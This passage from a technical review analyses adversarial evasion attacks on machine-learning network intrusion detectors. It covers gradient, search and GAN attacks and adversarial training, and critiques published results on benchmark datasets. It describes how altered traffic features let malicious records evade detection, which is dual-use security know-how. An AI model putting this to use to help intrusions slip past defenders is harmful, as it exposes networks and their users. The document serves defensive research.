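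Warzyński and Kołaczek called their results preliminary and did not report the perturbation budget. An evasion rate of 100% means little without that budget, because with features scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of ε = 1 would let the attacker replace every value in the record.

### Why the attacks are hard to rank

Carlini-Wagner may rank low in Wang's experiments partly because Wang measured the attacks by AUC. An attack that minimises the change to a record can stop as soon as the record crosses the decision threshold. Suppose every benign record scores 0.1 and the attack moves every malicious record to 0.49. All the malicious records evade a detector with a threshold of 0.5, but they still score higher than the benign ones, so the AUC remains a perfect 1. FGSM takes a step of fixed size and can push records far beyond the threshold, which lowers the AUC much more.

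The attacks differ less in their effect on detection rates. *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* tested seven attacks, three of them versions of Carlini-Wagner, on a two-class perceptron with two hidden layers of 256 units. The researchers altered only the malicious records in the NSL-KDD test set. Almost all the attacks reduced the detection rate from 75% to about 24%.

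The 24.88% detection rate after FGSM probably overstates the network's resistance. The rate before the attacks was 75.11%, and the two add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if FGSM had reversed nearly every classification. It likely pushed each record away from the network's own prediction instead of the true label, which would have made malicious records that had already passed as benign detectable. A real attacker would leave those records unchanged, as Sheatsley and colleagues did, and almost all malicious records would evade detection.

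The ranking also varies with the network and the attacker's goal. Alatwi and Morisset describe an experiment by Jeong and colleagues on NSL-KDD in which JSMA reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network by 55% on average, compared with 44% for FGSM. In tests by Huang and colleagues on three port-scan detectors, FGSM was weak overall but cut the accuracy of an LSTM, a network that processes sequences, by more than 50%.

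*Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security* (2019) tested Kitsune, a lightweight detector for networks of connected devices. FGSM, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner and an elastic-net attack (which also penalises the sum of the changes) all got malicious traffic past the detector every time. Changing 1.38 input features on average was enough. When the goal was to make benign traffic trigger an alert, Carlini-Wagner and the elastic-net attack again succeeded every time, but FGSM succeeded in only 4% of cases and JSMA in none.

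Researchers also give the attacks different budgets. *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness* (2025) uses an ε of 0.2 for FGSM but 0.3 for BIM and PGD, so any difference in their results reflects the larger ε as well as the repeated steps. It runs BIM and PGD for 100 iterations but Carlini-Wagner for only nine, which may be too few for a slow optimisation method.

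### Adversarial training on NSL-KDD

Adversarial training adds altered records, with their correct labels, to the training data. In the form that Madry and colleagues proposed for images, the developer solves a problem with two parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of J(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ within ε ]

The inner part finds the most damaging change to each record, usually with PGD. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. Each adjustment can create new weaknesses, so the attack has to run repeatedly throughout training.

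Debicha and colleagues used a simpler procedure on NSL-KDD. They generated altered records with PGD, mixed them with unaltered ones and trained the network on the mixture. Their two-class network had two hidden layers of 512 units.

Without this defence, the network's accuracy fell from 99.61% to 14.13% under FGSM, and to 8.85% under BIM and PGD. About 53% of the test records are normal, so accuracy would have stayed near 53% even if every malicious record had evaded detection. The team must therefore have altered normal records too, and made the network flag them as attacks.

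The accuracy figures set a lower limit on the evasion rate. Of the 25,193 test records, 11,725 are malicious. Under PGD, the network classified about 2,230 records correctly. Even if all of these were malicious, it detected only 19% of the attacks, so at least 81% evaded it. The same calculation for FGSM gives an evasion rate of at least 70%.

Those results come from the largest budgets tested. The team standardised each feature, so the ε of 0.7 it used for some of the training records means 0.7 standard deviations, not 70% of the feature's range. For a feature such as byte count, where a few huge transfers inflate the standard deviation, this may be many times the value in an ordinary record.

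To test the defence, Debicha and colleagues varied the ε used to make the altered training records and the proportion of the training data those records made up (30%, 50%, 70% or 90%). They then attacked each retrained network with PGD at increasing strength.

Retraining made the network more accurate under attack than training on unaltered records alone, but a strong enough attack still reduced its accuracy considerably. A larger ε in training helped up to a point, and a larger share of altered records helped only when that ε was 0.7. Debicha and colleagues suggest that the network's dropout layers, which switch off random units during training to prevent overfitting, may explain this. Once the network had enough altered records, more records of the same kind added little information.

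The defence also made the network slightly less accurate on unaltered traffic. The paper shows the loss in a graph without giving figures. How much this matters depends on which errors increase, because even a small rise in the false-positive rate can add thousands of false alerts a day on a busy network.

Debicha and colleagues used PGD both to make the training records and to test the defence, so their results do not show how the retrained network would perform against other attacks, such as Carlini-Wagner or JSMA. JSMA makes large changes to a few features instead of small changes to many. Debicha's thesis lists vulnerability to attacks not used in training as a main drawback of the method.

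Abusnaina and colleagues, whose work Alatwi and Morisset review, developed FlowMerge, an attack that combines a flow's features with those of a flow from the class the attacker wants to imitate. Adversarial training strengthened their convolutional network against standard gradient attacks but not against FlowMerge. Piplai and colleagues trained a classifier on adversarial examples produced by a generative network, then attacked it with FGSM, which succeeded at least 41% of the time.

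An earlier test, published by Martins and colleagues in 2019, covered more attacks. They tried adversarial training on six kinds of classifier, using denial-of-service records from NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017 that they altered with FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. All six classifiers performed better under attack after retraining. This test came two years before the study by Debicha and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first study of adversarial training for intrusion detection.

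### Does a deeper network resist better?

Developers often add layers to make a network more accurate. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2025) examines how this affects resistance to adversarial attacks. The researchers trained five networks, with one to five hidden layers, on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to separate attacks from benign traffic using 78 inputs. They then attacked the networks with FGSM at budgets of up to 0.1 standard deviations.

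| Hidden layers | Detection rate, no attack | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.08 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 93.3% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 97.8% | 88.5% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 95.6% | 43.1% | 28.5% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 95.4% | 53.9% | 32.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 91.5% | 59.2% | 24.6% | 0.0% |

Without an attack, all five networks detected at least 99.9% of the malicious records, so the extra layers brought no real benefit. Under the strongest attack, the network with one hidden layer detected 70% of them and the one with five detected none. Its accuracy was still 80%, because about four-fifths of the test records are benign.

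elShehaby and Matrawy repeated the experiment on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. At an ε of 0.1, accuracy fell from 88% to 35% with one hidden layer and from about 90% to 45% with five. The deeper network thus did slightly better on images. Their explanation is that images have so many inputs that even a shallow network is vulnerable. Traffic records have far fewer, which leaves an attacker less room until extra layers make the decision boundary more complex. They suggest using shallow networks and fewer features as a first line of defence.

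Traffic and images can be compared only loosely, because an ε of 0.1 does not mean the same for a standardised traffic feature as for a pixel. The traffic results also do not fully separate the effect of depth from that of size, since the number of weights and biases grows from about 5,000 with one hidden layer to 153,000 with five. But size alone does not explain the pattern. The four-layer network has almost as many weights and biases (145,000) as the five-layer one but resists attacks much better. It also has nearly five times as many as the three-layer one, yet does slightly better at the two largest budgets. The study gives one result per network, so some of these differences may come from chance in training.

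The study used only FGSM, so the shallow network's 99.8% detection rate at an ε of 0.06 is an upper bound on its detection rate against the best attack of that size. PGD might lower that rate.

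## Experiments that carry attacks over to random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression

Many detectors use a random forest, a support vector machine or logistic regression instead of a neural network. To test these models, researchers usually train a neural network on the same data as a surrogate, craft adversarial examples against it, and feed the altered records to the other classifiers to measure how well the attack transfers. According to the review by Martins and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues observed that models that misclassify the same altered input often assign it the same wrong class. This matters because an altered record helps the attacker evade detection only if the second model also classifies it as benign.

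### Forests have no useful gradient, and linear models have a simple one

A decision tree's output changes only when a value crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM would return the record unchanged. An attacker can instead search for evasions by querying the forest, but a surrogate model lets researchers reuse existing gradient attacks.

A random forest also classifies records by a majority vote of its trees. If 70 of 100 trees classify a record as malicious, the attacker has to change at least 21 of those votes to get a benign majority. A tree's vote can change only if the tree tests an altered feature.

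Linear models are much easier to analyse. In logistic regression, an attacker who knows the weights wᵢ and can move every feature by up to ε can lower the score by

ε · Σ|wᵢ|

A support vector machine (SVM) with a linear kernel has the same kind of score, so the formula applies to it too. With a nonlinear kernel, the effect of a feature on the score depends on the record's feature values.

An attacker with a surrogate has to guess the signs of the detector's weights. If the surrogate gives the right sign for features that hold a share *a* of the total absolute weight, the attack lowers the score by ε(2a − 1) · Σ|wᵢ|. The score doesn't change if the signs are right for only half the weight, and it falls by 60% of the full amount if they are right for 80%. For a detector with 120 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.5, an attack with the 80% surrogate and an ε of 0.05 lowers the score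 by 1.8, compared with 3 when every sign is right. A probability of 0.95 then falls only to 0.76, and getting it below 0.5 takes an ε of just over 0.08.

JSMA, which changes few features, can also greatly reduce a linear model's accuracy, because moving a scaled feature from 0 to 1 changes the score by that feature's whole weight.

### The first comparisons, on NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017

Alshahrani, Alghazzawi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks against supervised machine learning based network intrusion detection systems*, credit Rigaki and Elragal with the first test of adversarial attacks on intrusion detection, in 2017. They tested five classifiers on NSL-KDD: a decision tree, a random forest, a linear SVM, a voting ensemble of these three, and a multilayer perceptron. Haroon (2022), in *Adversarial Training Against Adversarial Attacks for Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection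 Systems*, describes how Rigaki and Elragal generated the altered records with JSMA against a multilayer perceptron and then tested the other models on them. They also ran FGSM but reported classification results only for JSMA.

The attacks made every classifier worse. Pacheco and Sun report that accuracy fell by 27% for the linear SVM, the most affected model, and by 18% for the random forest, the most resilient. Rigaki's master's thesis, *Adversarial Deep Learning Against Intrusion Detection Classifiers* (2017), gives a range of 5% to 28% across classifiers.

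These summaries don't make clear whether the falls are in percentage points or are shares of the original accuracy. Points are more likely for the first two figures, because Pacheco and Sun write "34%" for a fall from 0.72 to 0.38 in their own experiments. The difference is modest, since an SVM that started at 77%, a typical score on the official test set, would have ended at about 50% if the fall is in points and 56% if it is a share.

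JSMA changed only 6% of the features, or seven or eight of about 120 encoded inputs. The thesis presents this small change as a reason to consider the attack practical. It also states that the attack assumes no knowledge of the original classifier, whereas Haroon lists the experiment as white-box. Both descriptions are defensible because the attacker knows everything about the perceptron and nothing about the forest. Alshahrani and colleagues point out that the attacker still needs to know which features the target uses.

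Two years later, Martins and colleagues extended the comparison to four attacks and to CIC-IDS2017, trying to make denial-of-service records look normal to six classifiers. These were a decision tree, a random forest, naive Bayes (which treats the features as independent), an SVM, a neural network and a denoising autoencoder (which learns to reconstruct clean records from noisy ones). Haroon reports that AUC fell by 13% on NSL-KDD and 40% on CIC-IDS2017.

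According to Pacheco and Sun, the autoencoder was the most robust of the six models. But Haroon notes that the autoencoder and naive Bayes had performed poorly on the unaltered records, while the decision tree and random forest were among the best. A low initial score has less room to fall, so a small drop is weak evidence of robustness.

### Pacheco and Sun on newer data

Pacheco and Sun attacked detectors trained on UNSW-NB15 (ten classes) and 5% of Bot-IoT (five classes). After one-hot encoding and min-max scaling, the datasets had 206 and 65 inputs, respectively. They altered test records to make a multilayer perceptron classify them as "normal", then tested an SVM, a decision tree and a random forest on the same records. They used one set of attack parameters for both datasets and averaged the results of ten runs.

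The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points. The perceptron's figures are the differences between its reported accuracies before and after each attack.

| | UNSW-NB15: JSMA | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | Bot-IoT: JSMA | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (surrogate) | 34 | 33 | 51 | 46 | 53 | 47 |
| SVM | 35 | 44 | 37 | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| Decision tree | 10 | 40 | 46 | 51 | 51 | 34 |
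| Random forest | 1 | 30 | 32 | 13 | 52 | 39 |
| Share of inputs changed | 11% | 78% | 65% | 43% | 52% | 65% |

Pacheco and Sun conclude that the random forest was the most resilient classifier and the SVM the least. Averaged over the three attacks, the forest lost 21 points on UNSW-NB15 and 35 on Bot-IoT, while the SVM lost 39 and 49. Most of the forest's advantage comes from the results under JSMA. Under FGSM on Bot-IoT, the three target classifiers were within three points of each other.

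The share of changed inputs helps explain this. JSMA altered 22 of the 206 UNSW-NB15 inputs on average, and many trees in the forest would have tested few or none of those 22. When an attack changed more than half of the inputs, the forest lost at least 30 points.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Under JSMA on Bot-IoT, the forest lost only 13 points of accuracy, but its AUC for the normal class fell by 0.49. The decision tree lost 51 points of accuracy, but its AUC did not fall. Confusing one attack family with another, such as labelling a flood as a scan, lowers accuracy even though the detector would still raise an alert. It does not affect this AUC, which measures only how well the model separates normal records from the rest. The forest may therefore have been the easier target for an attacker who wants to pass as normal.

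Pacheco and Sun attribute the larger falls on Bot-IoT to its smaller number of features. The formula for linear models suggests that fewer features should mean smaller falls, since the attacker has fewer inputs to change. A simpler explanation is that the Bot-IoT models started with higher scores and so had more to lose. The perceptron started at 90% or more on Bot-IoT and 72% on UNSW-NB15. After the attacks it scored between 37% and 48% on Bot-IoT, and between 21% and 39% on UNSW-NB15.

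The attacks also relied on different kinds of features in each dataset. On UNSW-NB15, all three most often changed the number of bytes sent by the source, which an attacker can partly control. On Bot-IoT, the most altered features included the start time of the connection and a sequence number. These are easy to change in a table, but they describe when and in what order the software recorded the traffic rather than what the traffic did.

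### Experiments that include logistic regression

Haroon ran JSMA and FGSM against a multilayer perceptron on three datasets and tested the altered records on six classifiers. The table gives the accuracy of four of these classifiers on unaltered records, on records altered by JSMA and on records altered by FGSM.

| Classifier | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 | CIC-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 81.1 / 44.8 / 50.9% | 73.0 / 7.3 / 21.9% | 99.8 / 84.3 / 58.4% |
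| Random forest | 79.7 / 44.8 / 54.3% | 74.4 / 13.5 / 33.5% | 99.8 / 84.9 / 81.7% |
| SVM | 76.6 / 57.9 / 19.6% | 62.0 / 50.7 / 27.7% | 80.3 / 80.3 / 70.5% |
| Logistic regression | 80.5 / 31.5 / 26.1% | 63.4 / 50.8 / 38.0% | 96.7 / 83.1 / 50.0% |

On NSL-KDD, logistic regression and the SVM lost 54 and 57 points under FGSM, about twice as much as the tree and the forest, as the formula predicts. On UNSW-NB15, the tree and the forest lost more.

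Accuracy does not show how the malicious records were classified, but Haroon also reports F1 scores. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of records assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's records that the model finds). The unweighted average of F1 over all classes is low when a classifier gives almost every record the same label.

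Three of the results look very different in this light:

- After JSMA on NSL-KDD, the tree and the forest scored 44.8%, with F1 scores of 0.13 and 0.12. About 43% of the official test records are normal, so a model that called everything normal would score 43% with an F1 of 0.12. Nearly all the malicious records probably passed.
- After JSMA on UNSW-NB15, the tree scored 7.3% with an F1 of 0.013. This fits a model that put almost every record in one class with about 7% of the records. Fuzzers make up 7.4% of the official test set. If the tree labelled everything as a fuzzer, it raised an alert for every connection, and the largest fall in the table involved no evasion.
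- On CIC-IDS2017, JSMA did not lower the SVM's accuracy at all. But about 80% of this dataset is benign, and the SVM's F1 was only 0.06 before the attack. It was already calling nearly everything benign.

The forest's 81.7% after FGSM on CIC-IDS2017 is similarly misleading, since its F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.09.

Alshahrani and colleagues compared logistic regression with a decision tree on CIC-IDS2017 and found that their attack hurt the tree more. The attack added 50,000 synthetic records, produced by a generative network, to a test set of about 850,000 records (30% of the original data) and left the existing records unchanged. The synthetic records made up under 6% of the enlarged test set, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by at most about six points. They may also not correspond to any working attack, so the result is weak evidence that logistic regression resists evasion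 better.

*Adversarial machine learning for network intrusion detection* (2022) covers more models, including four that each combine many simpler ones (AdaBoost, bagging, gradient boosting and a random forest), as well as logistic regression, a decision tree, an SVM and a deep network. It tests several attacks on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 and concludes that a classifier's robustness depends on the attack. Haroon's figures fit that conclusion better than they fit any fixed ranking of classifiers by robustness.

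### Where the rankings disagree

The next table ranks the SVM, decision tree, random forest and logistic regression by points of accuracy lost, leaving out any that a study did not include. The ranking for Rigaki and Elragal is the one Haroon reports.

| Experiment | Dataset and attack | Most affected | Least affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigaki and Elragal | NSL-KDD, JSMA | SVM | random forest |
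| Haroon | NSL-KDD, JSMA | logistic regression | SVM |
| Haroon | NSL-KDD, FGSM | SVM | random forest |
| Pacheco and Sun | UNSW-NB15, JSMA | SVM | random forest |
| Haroon | UNSW-NB15, JSMA | decision tree | SVM |
| Pacheco and Sun | UNSW-NB15, FGSM | SVM | random forest |
| Haroon | UNSW-NB15, FGSM | decision tree | logistic regression |
| Pacheco and Sun | Bot-IoT, Carlini-Wagner | SVM | decision tree |
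| Haroon | CIC-IDS2017, FGSM | logistic regression | SVM |

The results conflict most for JSMA on UNSW-NB15. The random forest lost one point in Pacheco and Sun's experiment and 61 in Haroon's, while the SVM lost 35 points in the first and 11 in the second. Both experiments used a multilayer perceptron as the surrogate, the CleverHans library and all ten classes.

Pacheco and Sun used min-max scaling, while Haroon standardised the inputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A JSMA step of 1 therefore covers a feature's whole range in Pacheco and Sun's study but only one standard deviation in Haroon's. Attack code for images often clips inputs to between 0 and 1. If Haroon's code did this, it would have set every below-average value to 0, even in features that JSMA had not selected. This could explain why the tree put almost everything in one class, but Haroon does not report the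 settings in enough detail to check.

Encoding affects trees and linear models differently. A tree usually splits a one-hot column at 0.5, so an FGSM step of 0.1 cannot change the result of that test. The same step changes a linear model's score by a tenth of the column's weight. Standardising protects the tree even more because it widens the gap between the column's two values. If only 1% of records have a 1 in the column, the values lie about ten standard deviations apart.

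A tree can be more fragile than a linear model on numerical features. Suppose src_bytes ranges from 0 to 10,000 and a tree separates connections that sent nothing from those that sent 28 bytes. Its threshold is about 0.0014 after scaling. An ε of 0.01 equals 100 bytes, which is enough to move an empty connection far past that threshold, but a linear model's score would barely change. How well a forest resists a given ε therefore depends on which features it uses and how close its thresholds are to the records.

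The effect of the choice of surrogate is harder to assess, because each of these transfer experiments used only one network. A classifier might do well because it is robust or because it has little in common with a perceptron. The surrogate's own losses don't show which explanation is right either. Under FGSM on UNSW-NB15, Pacheco and Sun's SVM lost 44 points, 11 more than the perceptron the attack was designed to fool.

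### A forest that fails at the smallest budget

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* is the most recent of these comparisons and reaches the opposite conclusion to Pacheco and Sun. It uses ACI-IoT-2023, which has 1.2 million records of traffic from connected devices, with 30 standardised features. The paper compares a random forest with a convolutional network and an LSTM. It uses white-box attacks on both networks, and the convolutional network is also the surrogate.

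| Accuracy | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 95.5% | 49.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 51.3% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.6% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

Benign records make up 26.9% of the test set (66,299 of 246,283). The forest's accuracy under attack is almost exactly the same, as it would be if the forest classified nearly every record as benign. At the smallest FGSM budget, the paper reports an F1 score, weighted by class size, of 0.116, close to the 0.114 that a classifier would score by labelling every record benign. The evasion rate was therefore probably close to 100%.

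The paper attributes the forest's collapse to its decision boundaries, which are abrupt steps along single features. A tiny change can push a record over a threshold and send it down a different branch. The networks' boundaries are smoother, so crossing them takes a larger change. This fits the table, where the networks lose accuracy gradually and the forest loses nearly all of its accuracy at once.

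Thresholds cannot be the whole explanation, because Pacheco and Sun's forest had them too. The features probably matter as well, because the 30 inputs include an identifier for each flow and the time of recording. If the attacks in a dataset took place at particular times, a forest can reach 99.98% by learning those times, and a slight shift in the timestamp would then be enough to fool it. The paper does not report a test without these features.

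Transfer is also a doubtful explanation for the forest's failure. At an ε of 0.01, the surrogate still classified the FGSM records with 95.5% accuracy, so most of the records that fooled the forest did not fool the network used to generate them. The paper also rates the forest unsuitable under distribution shift, which it tested partly by adding random noise. Both findings suggest that almost any small change to the input reduces the forest's accuracy.

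The paper recommends convolutional networks for detectors that face adversarial attacks. That advice rests mainly on results at the smallest attack budget, since PGD at an ε of 0.1 reduced all three models to between 28% and 30%. The paper also describes six fully connected layers in its "convolutional" model, which makes it closer to a large multilayer perceptron, and the LSTM receives each record as a sequence of length one. The results therefore compare a forest with two neural networks on one dataset, and are not evidence for convolution itself.

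### Retraining on altered records

Haroon also retrained the classifiers with JSMA records and tested them against both attacks. These are the NSL-KDD accuracies before and after retraining.

| Classifier | JSMA, before | JSMA, after | FGSM, before | FGSM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 44.8% | 100.0% | 50.9% | 14.3% |
| Random forest | 44.8% | 99.9% | 54.3% | 34.2% |
| SVM | 57.9% | 83.3% | 19.6% | 15.5% |
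| Logistic regression | 31.5% | 97.4% | 26.1% | 14.5% |

The scores against JSMA are too good to accept as they stand. The retrained tree classified only 79% of the unaltered test records correctly but got every altered one right, including attack types that do not occur in the NSL-KDD training data. The paper describes generating altered records from the test set, so the most likely explanation is that the same records, or close copies, were used for both retraining and testing.

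Retraining against JSMA made all four classifiers more vulnerable to FGSM. Training with FGSM records raised logistic regression's accuracy under JSMA from 31.5% to 60.1%, lowered the SVM's from 57.9% to 53.6%, and hardly changed the accuracy of the decision tree and random forest.

In 2019, Martins and colleagues got better results by training on three attacks and testing on the fourth. According to Haroon, the loss of AUC fell from 13% to 4% on NSL-KDD and from 40% to 18% on CIC-IDS2017, and the random forest lost only 0.1% on each. Training on several attacks may keep a model from learning patterns specific to one of them. But the task was also easier, because the models only had to separate denial of service from normal traffic. The held-out attack was also often similar to one in the training data, since three of the four attacks tend to change most of the features.

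## Experiments with search and generative methods, and the random-noise comparison

Several research groups have tested attacks that use only a classifier's outputs. Most of these attacks also work on random forests, which have no useful gradient, but they must query the detector, or a substitute for it, many times. They also tend to make large changes to a record, so their results mean little unless compared with how often random changes to the same features evade the detector.

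### How the methods work

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered versions of one malicious record and scores each version by the classifier's probability that it is benign. Crossover joins the first part of one version to the last part of another, and mutation gives a randomly chosen feature a new value. High-scoring versions are more likely to survive into the next generation, and the highest-scoring version at the end is the adversarial example.

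Particle swarm optimisation also starts with many altered versions, called particles, but moves them around instead of recombining them. In the usual form, a particle at position x with velocity v updates both at every step:

v ← w·v + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x), then x ← x + v

Here p is the best position this particle has found, g is the best position any particle has found, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The constant w sets how much of its old velocity the particle keeps, and c₁ and c₂ set how strongly p and g attract it.

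Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. To find the slope for feature i, the attacker submits two records that differ slightly in that feature:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where h is a small step and eᵢ is a vector that changes only feature i. This takes two queries per feature. One full gradient for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels takes 536,406 queries, so ZOO updates only a few pixels at a time. An encoded NSL-KDD record needs only about 240. The attacker has to see probabilities, because such a small step rarely changes the label. ZOO is also a poor fit for random forests, because most of the estimated slopes would be zero.

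A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. In these attacks, the generator alters malicious records, and the discriminator learns to imitate the detector's predictions, in effect serving as a surrogate model that keeps learning during the attack. The generator learns how to change its output using the discriminator's gradients. Once trained, it can alter a new record in a single pass, while the other three methods have to start again for each record.

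### Eleven classifiers and a random baseline

Alhajjar and colleagues tested a genetic algorithm, particle swarm optimization and a GAN on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. On NSL-KDD, they let the attacks change 29 of the encoded inputs and kept the other 93 fixed, including the protocol, the service and the connection's status flag. Numerical features could only increase, binary features could flip, and pairs such as same_srv_rate and diff_srv_rate still had to add up to 1. On UNSW-NB15, the attacks could change 23 of 196 inputs. Some of these could also decrease, such as the time to live, which the sender sets freely. The study set no limit on the size of a change. Researchers disagree about which features attacks should be allowed to change.

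The genetic algorithm and the swarm altered records to maximise the probability of "benign" given by a voting ensemble, without querying the target classifiers. The ensemble combined the probabilities from an SVM, a decision tree, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours (which labels a record by its most similar training records). It also helped to train the GAN's discriminator. The team then ran the altered records through eleven classifiers, including the four in the ensemble. The test sets held 12,828 malicious records from NSL-KDD and 45,328 from UNSW-NB15.

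As a baseline, the team also changed records at random. They picked up to 15 changeable features, raised each to a random value between its current value and the maximum, repeated this 250 times and kept the best-scoring version. Keeping the best version makes this a crude search rather than plain noise, so a single random change would probably succeed less often.

The table shows the percentage of malicious records that each classifier labelled benign.

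| | Unaltered | Random changes | Particle swarm | Genetic algorithm | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NSL-KDD** | | | | | |
| SVM | 35.8 | 46.4 | 94.4 | >99.9 | 85.9 |
| Random forest | 37.8 | 45.5 | 34.0 | 46.4 | 85.9 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 27.0 | 38.9 | 44.4 | 77.9 | 86.2 |
| Logistic regression | 37.6 | 36.6 | 14.2 | 24.5 | 33.9 |
| Average of all eleven | 36.8 | 58.3 | 57.1 | 65.9 | 66.4 |
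| **UNSW-NB15** | | | | | |
| SVM | 0.4 | 77.7 | 96.9 | 98.9 | 22.0 |
| Random forest | 0.6 | 46.0 | 9.6 | 31.3 | 30.6 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.6 | 55.1 | 11.7 | 39.4 | 53.9 |
| Logistic regression | 2.5 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 91.3 | 71.5 |
| Average of all eleven | 5.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 73.7 | 49.9 |

Alatwi and Morisset give much higher averages for this study, such as 99.95% for the genetic algorithm on NSL-KDD, but that figure is the algorithm's result against the SVM alone, its best against any classifier.

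### What the search adds to random changes

The GAN's average evasion rate on NSL-KDD is 66.4%, but 36.8% of the attacks already evaded detection unaltered, partly because the test set contains attack types that are missing from the training data. Random changes add another 21 points. The GAN and the genetic algorithm each add only about 8 points more than random changes do, and the particle swarm adds nothing.

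On UNSW-NB15, nearly all the evasion came from the alterations, but again random changes were enough to produce most of it. The genetic algorithm's evasion rate was 11 points higher than that of random changes, the swarm's was the same and the GAN's was 13 points lower. Random changes fooled the random forest and the perceptron more often than any of the three designed attacks did.

Even the genetic algorithm's lead depends heavily on the four classifiers that guided it. Averaging the published rates separately for those four and for the other seven gives:

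| Average evasion rate (%) | Unaltered | Random changes | Particle swarm | Genetic algorithm | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, four in the ensemble | 39.5 | 71.8 | 80.9 | 87.2 | 68.7 |
| NSL-KDD, other seven | 35.3 | 50.6 | 43.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 |
| UNSW-NB15, four in the ensemble | 9.3 | 55.2 | 75.2 | 84.9 | 38.7 |
| UNSW-NB15, other seven | 2.5 | 67.7 | 56.4 | 67.3 | 56.2 |

Against the seven classifiers outside the ensemble, the genetic algorithm beat random changes by three points on NSL-KDD and did no better on UNSW-NB15. The swarm did worse than random changes on both datasets. Both methods seem to have found weaknesses specific to the ensemble, so their attacks transferred poorly. The GAN, by contrast, still beat random changes by 14 points on NSL-KDD, but it did 11 points worse than random changes on UNSW-NB15.

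The genetic algorithm also had far more attempts than the random baseline, which tried 250 candidates per record. With 100 versions in each of up to 1,000 generations, the algorithm could evaluate up to 100,000, although it stopped early once the score stopped improving. A random search with as many attempts might have closed some of the gap.

Alhajjar and colleagues conclude that the SVM and the decision tree were the most vulnerable classifiers, and advise against using either in intrusion detection. Both belonged to the ensemble that guided the attacks, but the case against the decision tree still holds because random changes alone got 91% of malicious records past it on NSL-KDD and 99.5% on UNSW-NB15. The case against the SVM is weaker, since random changes raised its evasion rate on NSL-KDD by only 11 points and the GAN got 22% of records past it on UNSW-NB15.

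Logistic regression on NSL-KDD caught more attacks after every kind of alteration than before. Its detection rate rose from 62% on unaltered records to 86% on those altered by the particle swarm, probably because the changes that made records look benign to the ensemble raised features that added to logistic regression's attack score. Gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, improved even more, with its evasion rate falling from 32% to 1%. On UNSW-NB15, however, a logistic regression model missed 87% of the records that the swarm altered.

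### Counting only the records that the detector first caught

An evasion rate over all malicious records counts those the detector would have missed anyway along with those it missed only because the attack changed them. The first group provides no evidence about the attack's effect. Altering a record can also make the detector catch it when it would otherwise have passed, as must have happened with logistic regression.

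For the random forest on NSL-KDD, the published rates are consistent with the attack succeeding on anywhere from 14% to 75% of the malicious records the forest originally flagged. Before any changes, the forest missed about 4,850 of the 12,828 malicious records and flagged the other 7,978. After the genetic algorithm altered all 12,828, the forest missed about 5,950. If these included every record it had originally missed, the attack succeeded on only 1,100 of the flagged records, or 14%. If they included none of those records, the attack succeeded on 5,950 of the flagged records, or 75%.

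More generally, if u is the evasion rate before the attack and a is the rate after it, the success rate over records first detected lies between

(a − u) / (1 − u) and a / (1 − u)

with the result kept between 0 and 1. The range narrows as u gets smaller. For the same forest and attack on UNSW-NB15, where u is only 0.6%, it runs from 30.8% to 31.5%.

The simplest solution is to alter only the attack records that the detector flags and report the share, s, that then pass. If the detector already misses a share u of the attack records before any are altered, the overall evasion rate is u + (1 − u)s, which is never lower than u.

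The rate over all records is still useful for assessing an attacker who cannot see the detector's outputs. This attacker doesn't know which records already get past the detector, so must alter all of them or none. Against logistic regression on NSL-KDD, altering none would have worked best.

### IDSGAN

Lin, Shi and Xue (2018) present the best-known generative attack on NSL-KDD in *IDSGAN*. They attacked seven kinds of classifier without using their weights or structure. Their generator takes a malicious record and nine random numbers and outputs new feature values. Features that the attack needs keep their original values, and binary features are rounded to 0 or 1. The discriminator learns from the detector's labels for normal and altered records. Lin, Shi and Xue trained the detectors on half of KDDTrain+ and the GAN on the other half, then tested with the attack records in KDDTest+.

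Which features stayed fixed depended on the attack family.

| Attack family | Held fixed | Open to change |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 9 connection features, 9 from the two-second window | 13 content features, 10 from the 100-connection window |
| U2R and R2L | 9 connection features, 13 content features | 9 from the two-second window, 10 from the 100-connection window |

Alatwi and Morisset object that the attack altered two features it should have left unchanged. Lin and colleagues did not test probing, which they regarded as similar to denial of service.

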